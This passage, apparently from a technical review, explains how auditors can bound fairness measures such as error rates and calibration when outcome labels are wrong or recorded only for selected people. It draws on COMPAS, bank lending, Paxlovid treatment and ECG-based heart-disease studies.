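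For calibration, Fogliato and colleagues compared the groups' rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. A chi-squared test found no significant difference (p = 0.49), so COMPAS appears calibrated for rearrest. But it would fail the same test for reoffending with as few as 20 hidden White reoffenders, fewer than 1% of White defendants, if all of them had a score of 8, where the groups' rearrest rates already differed most. When the researchers limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at any one level to about a tenth, the minimum rose to 30, spread over scores 6 to 8.

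A second test used a logistic regression to predict the outcome from score and race. COMPAS failed this test under some allocations when h was 0.04, and under every allocation when h was about 0.07.

The number 20 shows how little evidence passing the test provides, but not that COMPAS is badly miscalibrated. It is the worst case over all allocations, and failing the test means only that a difference is too large to attribute to chance. Clerical errors might be just as numerous. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. These errors would have the same effect only if they fell mostly in one direction and at one or two score levels.

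*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, argues that COMPAS is not biased as a measure of rearrest but is biased as a measure of reoffending. The bounds support a conditional version of this claim. Calibration for reoffending fails if arrests miss an extra 7% of White defendants, but it may hold if arrests miss reoffenders in the two groups about equally often.

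### A small gap in arrests could explain Pennsylvania's miscalibration

The same method can show that an apparent bias may not be real. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built a similar score from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. At the same score, police had rearrested a smaller share of White offenders than of Black offenders, and the chi-squared test decisively rejected calibration.

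They then looked for the fewest hidden White reoffenders that would let the score pass. The test data included 31,607 White offenders, of whom 13,552 had a recorded new offence. Adding 1,001 hidden reoffenders was enough, in which case 1,001/(13,552 + 1,001) = 6.9% of White reoffenders would have escaped notice. Of these hidden reoffenders, 879 were in the top five score levels.

This is again a favourable case, because it requires the missed people to have the right scores. In the logistic test, calibration was possible for some allocations when h was between about 0.03 and 0.13. With more hidden reoffenders than that, the score could underestimate White offenders' risk. The uncertainty matters because the obvious correction, lowering White offenders' scores, would widen the difference in how the courts treat the two groups. If the police simply catch fewer White reoffenders, that correction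 would also make the predictions of reoffending worse.

### What the simplifying assumptions leave out

Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests and that the police catch every Black reoffender. They describe both assumptions as implausible and make them mainly to keep the exposition simple. Instead of making the second assumption, one can read h as the extra share of White reoffenders whom the police miss.

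The formulas apply to each group separately, so an auditor can allow for hidden reoffenders in both, though this weakens some conclusions. Suppose h is 0.12 for White defendants. If 7% of Black defendants are also hidden reoffenders, the gap in false negative rates can close, but only if COMPAS rated all the hidden White reoffenders high risk and all the hidden Black ones low risk, which is hard to believe. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of this gap is uncertain unless the analyst bounds the errors in both groups.

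Extreme allocations like these also explain why the bounds are so wide. Fogliato and colleagues use a hypothetical population with two types of people to show that such allocations are possible. Everyone of the first type reoffends, but the police miss 40% of them. Fewer than half of the second type reoffend, and the police catch all who do. A score that flags only the first type therefore flags every hidden reoffender. The researchers call this example highly contrived. In a smoother simulation, where the chance of being caught rose or fell gradually with the risk of reoffending, some hidden reoffenders had high scores and others had low ones, so the worst-case bounds are probably too pessimistic.

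An analyst can narrow the results by assuming a constant error rate within each group and using people who are certain to reoffend as anchors, as described earlier. With four kinds of model, this approach produced estimates that arrests missed 12% to 18% of White reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders. Another estimator, which assumes that a person's features fully determine whether they reoffend, gave about 55% and 43%. Fogliato and colleagues attribute these results to violated assumptions and weak models. A believable value of h has to come from outside the dataset, for example from surveys of self-reported offending.

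The recorded rates may also need correcting before anyone adds hidden reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica assembled its data. Correcting it lowers the two-year rearrest rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%, which changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates. If the correction lowers both groups' rearrest rates by the same proportion, the value of h that equalises offending falls from 0.12 to about 0.10.

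### How software derives the bounds

Deriving bounds by hand takes new algebra for every measure and every assumption. In 2024, Fawkes and colleagues automated the work with Autobounds, a program by Duarte and colleagues. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that the program takes a causal graph, a question, a set of assumptions and the data, and returns the tightest range of answers compatible with them. All the variables must take a limited number of values. For a faulty label, the procedure has four steps:

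1. Draw the graph. Group membership A and the covariates X can influence both Y* and Ŷ, while Y* and A influence the recorded label Y. An optional arrow from X to Y lets the errors depend on the covariates. The auditor does not have X, so an unrecorded common cause takes its place.
2. Choose a sensitivity parameter. Fawkes and colleagues use P(Y ≠ Y*), the share of records that are wrong, and set a ceiling on it.
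3. List the *response types*. These are the possible rules for how each variable reacts to its causes. Because the variables are discrete, there are finitely many rules.
4. Search for the shares of people with each combination of response types that make the fairness measure as small or as large as possible, while still reproducing the data.

In the example of white COMPAS defendants, the police might arrest a person never, always, only if they reoffend, or only if they do not. Ruling out false arrests leaves "never" and "only if they reoffend". Combining these with the two ratings and with whether the person reoffends gives eight kinds of defendant. The program looks for eight shares that add up to 1, reproduce the four recorded cells, and limit people who reoffend but whom the police never arrest to at most 12% of the total. The highest false positive rate under these constraints is 29%,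 the same as the formula gives.

Some assumptions require the program to multiply unknown shares. If the police have the same probability α of missing any White reoffender, for example, the share who reoffended, had a high-risk rating and were caught is P(Ŷ = 1, Y* = 1) × (1 − α). The constraints are then polynomials, and an ordinary search can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Autobounds instead divides the possible values into regions, calculates an outer limit for each, and discards regions that cannot contain the answer. If it runs out of time, the range it returns may be wider than necessary but is still valid.

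### One missing arrow can give false security

Fawkes and colleagues tested the software on a COMPAS predictor, and its results matched the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues at every error level tested. They then changed the assumptions, allowing only false arrests instead of only missed ones, or removing the arrow from X to Y. Removing the arrow means that label errors are unrelated to the risk rating among people in the same group who did the same thing. The table applies these assumptions to the White defendants in ProPublica's counts, with exactly 12% of the labels wrong.

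| Errors in the arrest records | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reoffenders only | 5–29% | 37–60% | 59–94% |
| Missed reoffenders only, unrelated to the rating | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| False arrests only | 20–36% | 25–69% | 25–59% |
| False arrests only, unrelated to the rating | 23% | 35% | 51% |

When errors in the records are unrelated to the rating, every range shrinks to a single number. If the only errors are missed reoffenders, the recorded false negative rate is correct however many people the police missed, for the same reason that random label flipping leaves the true positive rate unchanged in Blum and Stangl. If the only errors are false arrests, the recorded false positive rate is correct.

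The narrower results look more informative, but they depend on removing an arrow between a label and covariates that the auditor never sees. Removing it assumes that police are as likely to miss a reoffender with a long arrest record as one with no record, which is doubtful wherever officers watch known offenders or certain neighbourhoods more closely. Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can be "dangerously misleading" and give a false sense of security. They recommend always starting with an analysis that assumes very little, so that analysts can see which later assumption narrows the range and decide whether they believe it.

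*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) bounds the causal effects of race, age and sex on the COMPAS score itself, and illustrates how much conclusions can depend on an arrow missing from the causal graph. The method first uses an algorithm and background knowledge to find a plausible graph. It then represents the unrecorded causes as variables with a limited number of values, draws thousands of models that fit the data, and reports the interval that contains 95% of the results. This avoids a worst-case search, but the interval depends partly on the prior probabilities the analyst gives to different models.

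African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a COMPAS score above 5. The graph had no path from race to the score, either directly or through criminal history, so the method set both effects to zero. It attributed the whole gap to unrecorded causes that race and the score share, with an interval from 23 to 28 points. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race, but they still regard the remaining gap as unfair. The interval does not account for the possibility that the graph wrongly omits a path. If policing gives Black defendants more prior arrests, there should be a path from race through criminal history. Where the graph allowed more paths, the results were much less precise. For age, the part of the gap due to shared causes could be anywhere from −26 to +32 points.

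### Several faults at once

Fawkes and colleagues also looked for three kinds of fault in standard fairness datasets. They report 14 datasets, but their itemised list contains 12 that involve a real decision. All 12 have at least one fault.

| Fault | Datasets with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The label stands in for something else | 9 |
| Selection leaves some people or outcomes out | 11 |
| The organisation's own policies affect the outcome | 11 |
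| All three | 8 |

These are judgements about how someone would use each dataset. In a bank marketing dataset, for example, the label is exactly what the bank wants to know, but the data include only customers who answered the phone. A diabetes dataset used to predict hospital readmission has no selection problem, but readmission is an imperfect sign of recurring illness and also depends on the quality of care. Both COMPAS datasets have all three faults.

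Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult income data, then allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The worst-case violation of equalised odds reached its maximum possible value. The effects of label errors and missing data roughly added up for gaps in false positive or false negative rates, but their combined effect on gaps in predictive value was smaller than the sum.

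A 5% error rate can matter so much partly because it is a share of all the records, while the errors can all fall in one small group. Suppose a group makes up a third of the data and a tenth of its members have label 1. Those people are 3.3% of the records, so a 5% error rate is enough for all their labels to be wrong. The group's true false negative rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%. An analyst who knows that such extremes are impossible has to add that knowledge to the program as a constraint.

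For each dataset, the researchers trained 18 classifiers, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints. They raised the amount of error and averaged the worst-case violations. From the most robust measure to the most fragile, the usual order was:

1. demographic parity;
2. equal false positive rates, or equal false negative rates;
3. equalised odds, which Fawkes and colleagues score by the larger of those two gaps;
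4. equal predictive values.

Label errors cannot affect demographic parity, though missing people can. The formulas of Fogliato and colleagues suggest why the other measures differ. For a given h, the width of the false positive rate's range is h divided by the share of people who did not reoffend. For the false negative rate, the divisor is the share who did, and for predictive value it is the share whom the tool flagged. Among White COMPAS defendants, the widths are 25, 23 and 34 percentage points, respectively. Predictive value has the widest range because COMPAS flagged only 35% of these defendants.

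The order of fragility should therefore change with the data, and it did. Positive predictive value was the most fragile measure on the Adult, bank marketing, credit card and COMPAS data. On the German credit, law school and student data, the most fragile measures tended to be negative predictive value and the false negative rate. Most people in the German data have the favourable label, so a classifier probably gives few people an unfavourable prediction. A few errors among those predictions can change the negative predictive value a lot. An auditor should calculate the ranges for each case instead of relying on the general ranking.

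### Newer methods and their limits

The main practical obstacle is computing time. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) notes that the computation needed for methods like Autobounds can grow rapidly with the number of variables and categories, and that these methods may not converge on complex problems. A fairness audit with three or four yes-or-no variables is small enough to avoid this, but one that adds income, age and neighbourhood may not be. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) offers a method that does not need a full causal graph. Its linear constraints make the optimisation much simpler, although weaker assumptions usually give wider ranges.

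*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) reports that the R package causaloptim derives exact formulas for bounds on a limited class of graphs, while Autobounds accepts any discrete graph but returns numerical bounds, along with a measure of how far they might be from the tightest ones. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) extends the Autobounds approach by adding experimental results as constraints, each of which can narrow the bounds.

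Much auditing research still deals only with sampling error. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed tests of whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance, using COMPAS as an example. The tests limit the risk of declaring a violation by chance, but they take the recorded label as given.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, found that studies of risk tools still often measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, and that field studies rarely discuss how the data might be distorted. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that many rearrest tools have been declared objective because people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same prediction. That check does not detect bias in the arrest record.

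An auditor may not need bounds if someone can establish the true label for a sample of people. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tested a model that identifies depression from health records. The researchers combined data from 872 patients who had a reliable diagnosis with data from another 28,766 who had none to estimate error rates by race. They found no statistically significant difference between White and non-White patients. This approach is harder to use for criminal offending. Reviewers can often establish whether a patient had depression from the patient's notes, but they can't identify undiscovered offences from a defendant's file.

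## When outcomes are recorded only for people who were selected

An auditor of COMPAS at least knows whether the police arrested each defendant again. A lender that wants to predict default has no outcome at all for the applicants it refused. Its records contain

Y = D × Y*,

where D = 1 if the applicant got a loan and Y* = 1 if the applicant would default on one, so label 1 is adverse here. The product is zero for every refused applicant, but that zero means only that there was no loan to default on.

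Suppose the lender funded 60% of its applicants and 20% of those borrowers defaulted, which is 12% of all applicants. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 12%. If all of them would have, it is 12% + 40% = 52%. The width of this range equals the share of applicants without a recorded outcome, so the range is widest for the group that the lender refused most often. In the earlier German credit example, it was 20 percentage points wide for older applicants and 40 for younger ones.

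Few people would believe that none of the refused applicants would default, or that all of them would. An analyst might assume that refused applicants would default at least as often as borrowers, but at most 10 percentage points more often. Between 20% and 30% of them would then default, which would put the rate for all applicants between 20% and 24%. The range narrows from 40 points to 4 only because of the assumption.

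### Ways to narrow the range

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express many such assumptions as limits on a single quantity. They write δ(V) for the default rate of refused applicants minus that of borrowers with the same V. Then

P(Y* = 1 | V) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, V) + P(D = 0 | V) × δ(V).

In the example, 20% + 40% × 10 points = 24%. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ at each V. Rambachan and colleagues call these limits *bounding functions*, and there are several ways to justify them.

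Assuming **no unmeasured confounding** sets δ to zero. This is reasonable if past decisions depended only on recorded information, and it lets the lender predict the missing outcomes from its borrowers' records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model to fill in the missing outcomes this way and estimate the gap between groups among all applicants.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas using court data could generally reproduce a judge's decisions. This makes the assumption more plausible there. But a judge who followed a formula strictly would release nobody from some categories of defendant, leaving no outcomes from which to predict what those defendants would do if released. The Harris County judges sometimes differed substantially in their decisions about similar defendants.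 These differences are unfair to defendants, but they help statisticians because a lenient judge's releases show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained.

**Decision-makers of differing leniency.** Suppose the lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers, who handle half each.

| Share of each officer's applicants | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|
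| Funded and repaid | 54% | 42% |
| Funded and defaulted | 16% | 8% |
| Refused | 30% | 50% |
| Possible default rate for all applicants | 16–46% | 8–58% |

Because the assignment was random, both officers' applicants have the same underlying default rate apart from chance differences. This rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 16% and 46%.

Earlier researchers used the same variation to get a single number. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed starting with the lenient officer's borrowers, 70 out of every 100 applicants, and using a model's scores to remove the riskiest 20. If fewer than 8 of the remaining 50 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. All 50 got loans, so their outcomes are known. The test can't evaluate a model that approves anyone the lenient officer turned down. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea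 to bail decisions in 2018.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull (2020) instead extrapolate to an imaginary decision-maker who approves everyone. With only two officers, the answer depends heavily on how one extrapolates. The default rate among borrowers is 16% for the strict officer and 23% for the lenient one, and extending a straight line through these rates gives 33% when everyone gets a loan. Doing the same with defaults as a share of all applicants, which are 8% and 16%, gives 28%. The extrapolation is safer if some decision-makers already approve nearly everyone.

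These designs also assume that the officer affects default only by granting or refusing the loan. They fail if, for example, lenient officers also set easier repayment terms.

**Proxy outcomes.** The lender may be able to see whether refused applicants defaulted on something else, such as a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that this proxy matches the target label equally often among refused applicants and borrowers with the same covariates. Suppose card and loan outcomes match for 85% of borrowers, and 10% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. Under the assumption, the two outcomes differ for 15% of refused applicants. If everyone who defaulted on a card would also have defaulted on the loan, another 15% would have defaulted only on the loan, for a total loan default rate of 25%. If none of them would have, the card defaulters make up 10 of the 15 percentage points, and the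 remaining 5% are the only applicants who would have defaulted on the loan. The assumption can fail because a refusal changes behaviour, for instance if refused applicants borrow more on their cards.

The analyst can also directly assume a limit on how much default rates differ between refused applicants and borrowers, as in the 20–24% example. Rambachan and colleagues usually express this limit as a ratio Γ, meaning that refused applicants default at most Γ times as often as borrowers with the same file. In the example, Γ is 30/20 = 1.5.

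| Assumption | Default rate, refused applicants | Default rate, all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 12–52% |
| Two officers, assigned at random | 10–85% | 16–46% |
| Proxy equally accurate for both | 5–25% | 14–22% |
| Refused applicants 0 to 10 points riskier | 20–30% | 20–24% |
| No unmeasured confounding | 20% | 20% |

An analyst who accepts two of these assumptions can combine them. With the proxy and the direct limit together, the overall rate is between 20% and 22%.

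### From default rates to error rates

A limit on δ also limits how good or bad a score can be. For a score R, the squared error of a prediction is

(R − Y*)² = R² + (1 − 2R)Y*.

When R is below one half, each additional default increases the error, so the worst case uses the upper limit on δ. When R is above one half, the worst case uses the lower limit. If the score gives everyone a 20% risk, the mean squared error is 0.16 for borrowers. If 20% to 30% of those refused loans would default, the error for all applicants is between 0.16 and 0.184.

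The true positive rate, here the share of defaulters the score flags as risky, is harder to bound because the missing defaults appear in both its numerator and denominator. Suppose refused applicants would default between 1 and 1.5 times as often as borrowers with the same flag.

| Per 100 applicants | Flagged as risky | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 20 | 40 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 6 | 6 |
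| Refused applicants | 30 | 10 |
| Refused applicants who would default | 9 to 13.5 | 1.5 to 2.25 |

Among borrowers, the score flags 6 of 12 defaulters, or 50%. The rate for all applicants is highest if the refused applicants include as many flagged defaulters and as few unflagged ones as possible: (6 + 13.5)/(12 + 13.5 + 1.5) = 72%. It is lowest in the opposite case: (6 + 9)/(12 + 9 + 2.25) = 65%. The rate for borrowers is below this range because the lender had already refused most of the people the score flags. When there are many covariates, Rambachan and colleagues find the two extremes with a linear program, which standard software can solve.

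The analyst still has to estimate two functions of V, the chance of funding and the borrowers' default rate, usually with machine learning, and errors in these estimates would distort the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues fit the two functions on one part of the data, calculate the bounds on another, and apply an influence-function correction like the one Zhang and colleagues used. For most of their bounds, the remaining fitting error then depends on the product of the errors in the two functions. If each function is off by 10%, the product is 1%. In simulations with 5,000 records and 500 covariates, the corrected estimate of an upper limit on individual risk had an error 1.9% larger than that of a method given the true functions, compared with 18.4% larger without the correction and data splitting.

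### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied these methods to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. An application led to a loan only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms, so an offer from another bank could be an unmeasured confounder.

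They first compared two risk scores. The standard score was trained on funded loans. The cautious score assumed that unfunded applicants would default up to twice as often as similar funded borrowers, and used the highest risk possible under that assumption. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

They then evaluated a standard score under different values of Γ. Its mean squared error was 0.143 if there was no unmeasured confounding, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if Γ could be as high as 2. Its AUC was 0.637 if there was no unmeasured confounding, and between 0.575 and 0.705 at a Γ of 1.5.

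The score appeared less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming no confounding, its error was 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges of possible error for the two groups first overlap at a Γ of 1.69, which is the breakdown value. To dismiss the disparity, an analyst would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Even then the disparity might remain, because at that value the ranges meet only if the error is at its highest for richer applicants and its lowest for poorer ones. If hidden risk were similar in both income groups, the disparity could persist at a larger Γ.

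The disparity may not reflect a worse score for poorer applicants. With a 2% default rate, a score that gave everyone the average risk would have a mean squared error of about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14, so the reported errors appear to be square roots of mean squared errors. Squaring them gives about 0.029 and 0.018, close to what one would expect if 2.9% of the poorer applicants and 1.9% of the richer ones defaulted and the score did little to identify which ones. The AUC supports this reading, since it was slightly higher for poorer applicants (0.616 against 0.603).

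The analysis also assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than similar borrowers. That is plausible for applicants the bank rejected, but some who declined the bank's offer may have had better offers because they were safer. A lower limit below 1 would allow for this and would probably reduce the breakdown value.

### When equalising error rates on the records makes things worse

Lenders may want to correct a score as well as evaluate it. Hardt and colleagues proposed giving each group its own cut-off, chosen so that the true positive rates match. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed that when a lender chooses these cut-offs using borrowers' records and then applies them to all applicants, a gap in true positive rates can remain, which they call *residual unfairness*.

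In this example, label 1 is again the favourable label and means that the applicant would repay. Each group has 100 applicants who would repay, 60 with strong files and 40 with weak ones. The lender funded everyone with a strong file, but it funded applicants with weak files more often if they were in group 1.

| Applicants who would repay | A = 1 | A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong file, funded | 60 | 60 |
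| Weak file, funded | 30 | 10 |
| Weak file, refused | 10 | 30 |
| *Model approves strong files only* | | |
| True positive rate among borrowers | 67% | 86% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 60% | 60% |
| *After matching the rates among borrowers* | | |
| True positive rate among borrowers | 86% | 86% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 83% | 60% |

The original model treats the groups equally, but it looks biased against group 1 in the records. To raise group 1's recorded rate to 86%, the lender must approve 57% of that group's weak files. This creates a real gap of 23 points against the group the lender had already treated more harshly.

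Kallus and Zhou proved that the remaining gap equals the difference between the groups in how much the true positive rate changes from the selected people to the whole population. Here the rate falls by 3 points in group 1 and by 26 in group 0. They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants and corrected a score using only the approved ones. For every cut-off in the advantaged group, the corrected cut-off for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been if everyone's outcomes had been known. In data from New York City's stop-and-frisk policing, they found that this kind of fairness adjustment perpetuated the injustices the policy is known for.

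Their remedy is to give more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the lender refused. In the example, each funded person in group 0 with a weak file counts as four, so the true positive rate becomes 60/(60 + 10 × 4) = 60%, the correct value. This works only if the lender has the files of the applicants it refused and its earlier decisions depended on nothing outside the applicants' files.

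The problem can persist even when a lender keeps retraining its model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give. In the paper's example, everyone would repay. A tenth of applicants have a feature that the model can treat only as favourable or irrelevant, and the rest have its opposite. With complete data, the best model ignores the feature. But once a lender accepts only people with the feature, retraining on their repayments gives it as much weight as the model allows, because the lender never sees that the others would have repaid too.

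One proposed method assigns each refused applicant a range for their chance of repaying, then trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. After one round of retraining, the model's distance from a model trained on every applicant's outcome is at most proportional to the average width of these ranges, with accepted applicants counted as having zero width. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training with every outcome.

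### Data from before a treatment existed

In medicine, the missing outcomes are often those of the people who were selected, because once a patient gets a drug, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) ask whether patients who would have died without a drug were equally likely to get it, whatever their group. The quantity of interest is P(D = 1 | Y* = 1), the treatment rate among patients who needed the drug most, where D = 1 means a patient was treated and Y* = 1 means the patient would have died untreated.

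Records from before the drug existed show how often untreated patients with given covariates died. Byun and colleagues assume that this risk has not changed and that, within each group, the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of covariates in both periods. They do not need to assume that doctors relied only on recorded information.

In their example, 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated at least 40 of the 90. They cannot have treated more than 50. The treatment rate among the patients in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew. In general, if t is the treatment rate and p is the risk of death at a given V,

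(t + p − 1)/p ≤ P(D = 1 | Y* = 1, V) ≤ t/p,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Calculating the bounds at each V and then averaging them gives a narrower range than using the overall rates.

The bounds are much less useful for rare outcomes. If 1% of patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 10%, the treated group could include all of those patients or none of them. Byun and colleagues had this problem when they studied Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using records of high-risk outpatients from a national US database. Their bounds were uninformative without further assumptions.

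They therefore introduced a sensitivity parameter γ. Among patients with the same covariates, those who would survive without the drug are assumed to be between 1/γ and γ times as likely to get it as those who would die. Among patients who would die without the drug, Black patients were treated at a lower rate than White patients for every γ up to 1.11, and at a lower rate than Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21. For comparison, diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. Byun and colleagues conclude that a hidden factor would have to be more influential than diabetes to explain the disparities.

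The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is small, and other recorded factors might have set a higher benchmark. But the result is more robust than that margin makes it look. When deaths are rare, each group's range runs from about t/γ to tγ, so the ranges overlap only if hidden information led doctors towards the neediest patients in one group and away from them in the other. If it affected treatment equally in both groups, the relative gap would stay about the same. A single hidden factor also cannot produce a γ larger than its own effect on treatment, and γ will be smaller than that effect unless the factor predicts death perfectly.

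The assumption that risk stayed the same may be harder to defend, because US regulators authorised Paxlovid in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. An equal fall in everyone's risk would hardly change the ranges, since they barely depend on p when p is small. But the results could change if risk fell more for some kinds of patients than for others.

For some outcomes, there is no earlier period from which to get the missing records. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who seems unlikely to recover. The patient's death then does not show whether recovery was possible. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover largely predicts when doctors withdraw treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients, including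 1,429 whose potential for recovery was unknown because life support was withdrawn or they had other fatal complications. For each of these 1,429 patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment.

Models with similar AUCs on the known cases could give very different probabilities for the hidden ones. When Shen and colleagues trained their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known cases. A hospital therefore cannot choose between such models by looking only at patients with known outcomes. Nobody can check the experts' estimates, so these results don't show which version was better overall.

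### A heart model that ranks untested patients backwards

A model trained only on selected people can also learn the reverse of the true relation. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery, and the AUC among tested patients was between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers checked the scores against major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

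Their explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test result, so the tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually ill. The table uses the testing probabilities from the paper's simulation and assumes that 10% of all patients have heart disease that an ECG cannot detect.

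| | Normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested, out of 1,000 | 203 | 900 |
| Share with disease, tested patients | 43% | 42% |
| Share with disease, untested patients | 7% | 42% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank patients with a normal ECG as slightly higher-risk than those with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, an abnormal ECG carries about six times the risk of a normal one. In the simulation, this reversal required both selective testing and a substantial share of undetectable disease.

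To test the explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different kinds of heart disease on ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, and applied the models to the untested American patients. The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. The share of patients with a major cardiovascular event fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of the angina model's scores to 5.7% in the highest tenth. A model for all these conditions together had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than chance.

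The researchers had expected that NSTEMI, another type of heart attack, might also be hard to detect because the ECG can look normal, but its model reached an AUC of 0.680. Part of the fall in AUC between tested and untested patients may also come from switching the outcome to cardiovascular events, which can have causes other than missed heart disease. That switch alone would not explain why some models ranked patients backwards while others, evaluated on the same events, did not.

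Reweighting did not solve the problem when the weights used only the ECG. In a simulation, it worked only when the weights also used the information that led doctors to test patients. This is the limitation of Kallus and Zhou's remedy. Here, the unrecorded information reverses the ranking instead of just making it less accurate.

### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Some decisions can be made without knowing or estimating the missing outcomes. In the United States, an employer's selection method can be unlawful if an alternative would serve its legitimate needs with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies when an existing yes-or-no rule has a better alternative. A rule is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other rule can improve accuracy for one group,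 or narrow the gap in approval rates, without worsening another of these measures.

The key step is to assume that every missing outcome would have supported the existing rule. Suppose a lender's rule refuses applicants with weak files, but loan officers had earlier funded 80 out of every 100 such applicants. Of those 80, 60 repaid and 20 defaulted. In the best case for the rule, the 20 people who got no loan would all have defaulted too. Refusing everyone would then be right for 40 people and approving everyone would be right for 60, so approval is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. If officers had funded only 60 people, of whom 45 repaid, refusal could be right for up to 55, and the data could not show which choice was more accurate.

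Liu and colleagues prove that if the existing rule is not on the frontier in this most favourable case, it is not on the frontier for any set of missing outcomes. Their method then constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. This alternative also gives the largest improvement that the lender can guarantee to both groups at once. The lender can check all this by minimising a function of two numbers.

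The theorem covers accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness measured by approval rates. It requires recorded examples of both outcomes for practically every kind of applicant, so it does not apply where a lender never funded certain kinds of applicants. The work is still a preliminary draft without a real-world application.

Other decisions depend on a model's largest errors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives the exact range for a model's tail loss, meaning its average loss on, say, the worst 5% of predictions, given a limit on how much the odds of default can differ between people with and without recorded outcomes. The study used 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. Of the three models compared, one that gave defaults double weight in training had the smallest tail loss among borrowers,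 at 0.661. For all applicants, assuming no unmeasured confounding, its estimated tail loss was the largest, at 0.813, while the other two models kept their order. The estimate relies on extrapolation, because 180,903 of the applicants had credit scores below 660 and nobody in that range had received a loan.

To check the method against known outcomes, Mansouri hid about 55% of the borrowers' labels in 20 different ways and compared three models each time. When Mansouri assumed no confounding, the method ranked every pair of models for two tail sizes, and 16 of the 120 rankings were wrong. With the correct limit on the odds, it correctly ranked 37 of the 60 pairs for the 5% tail and left the other 23 undecided.

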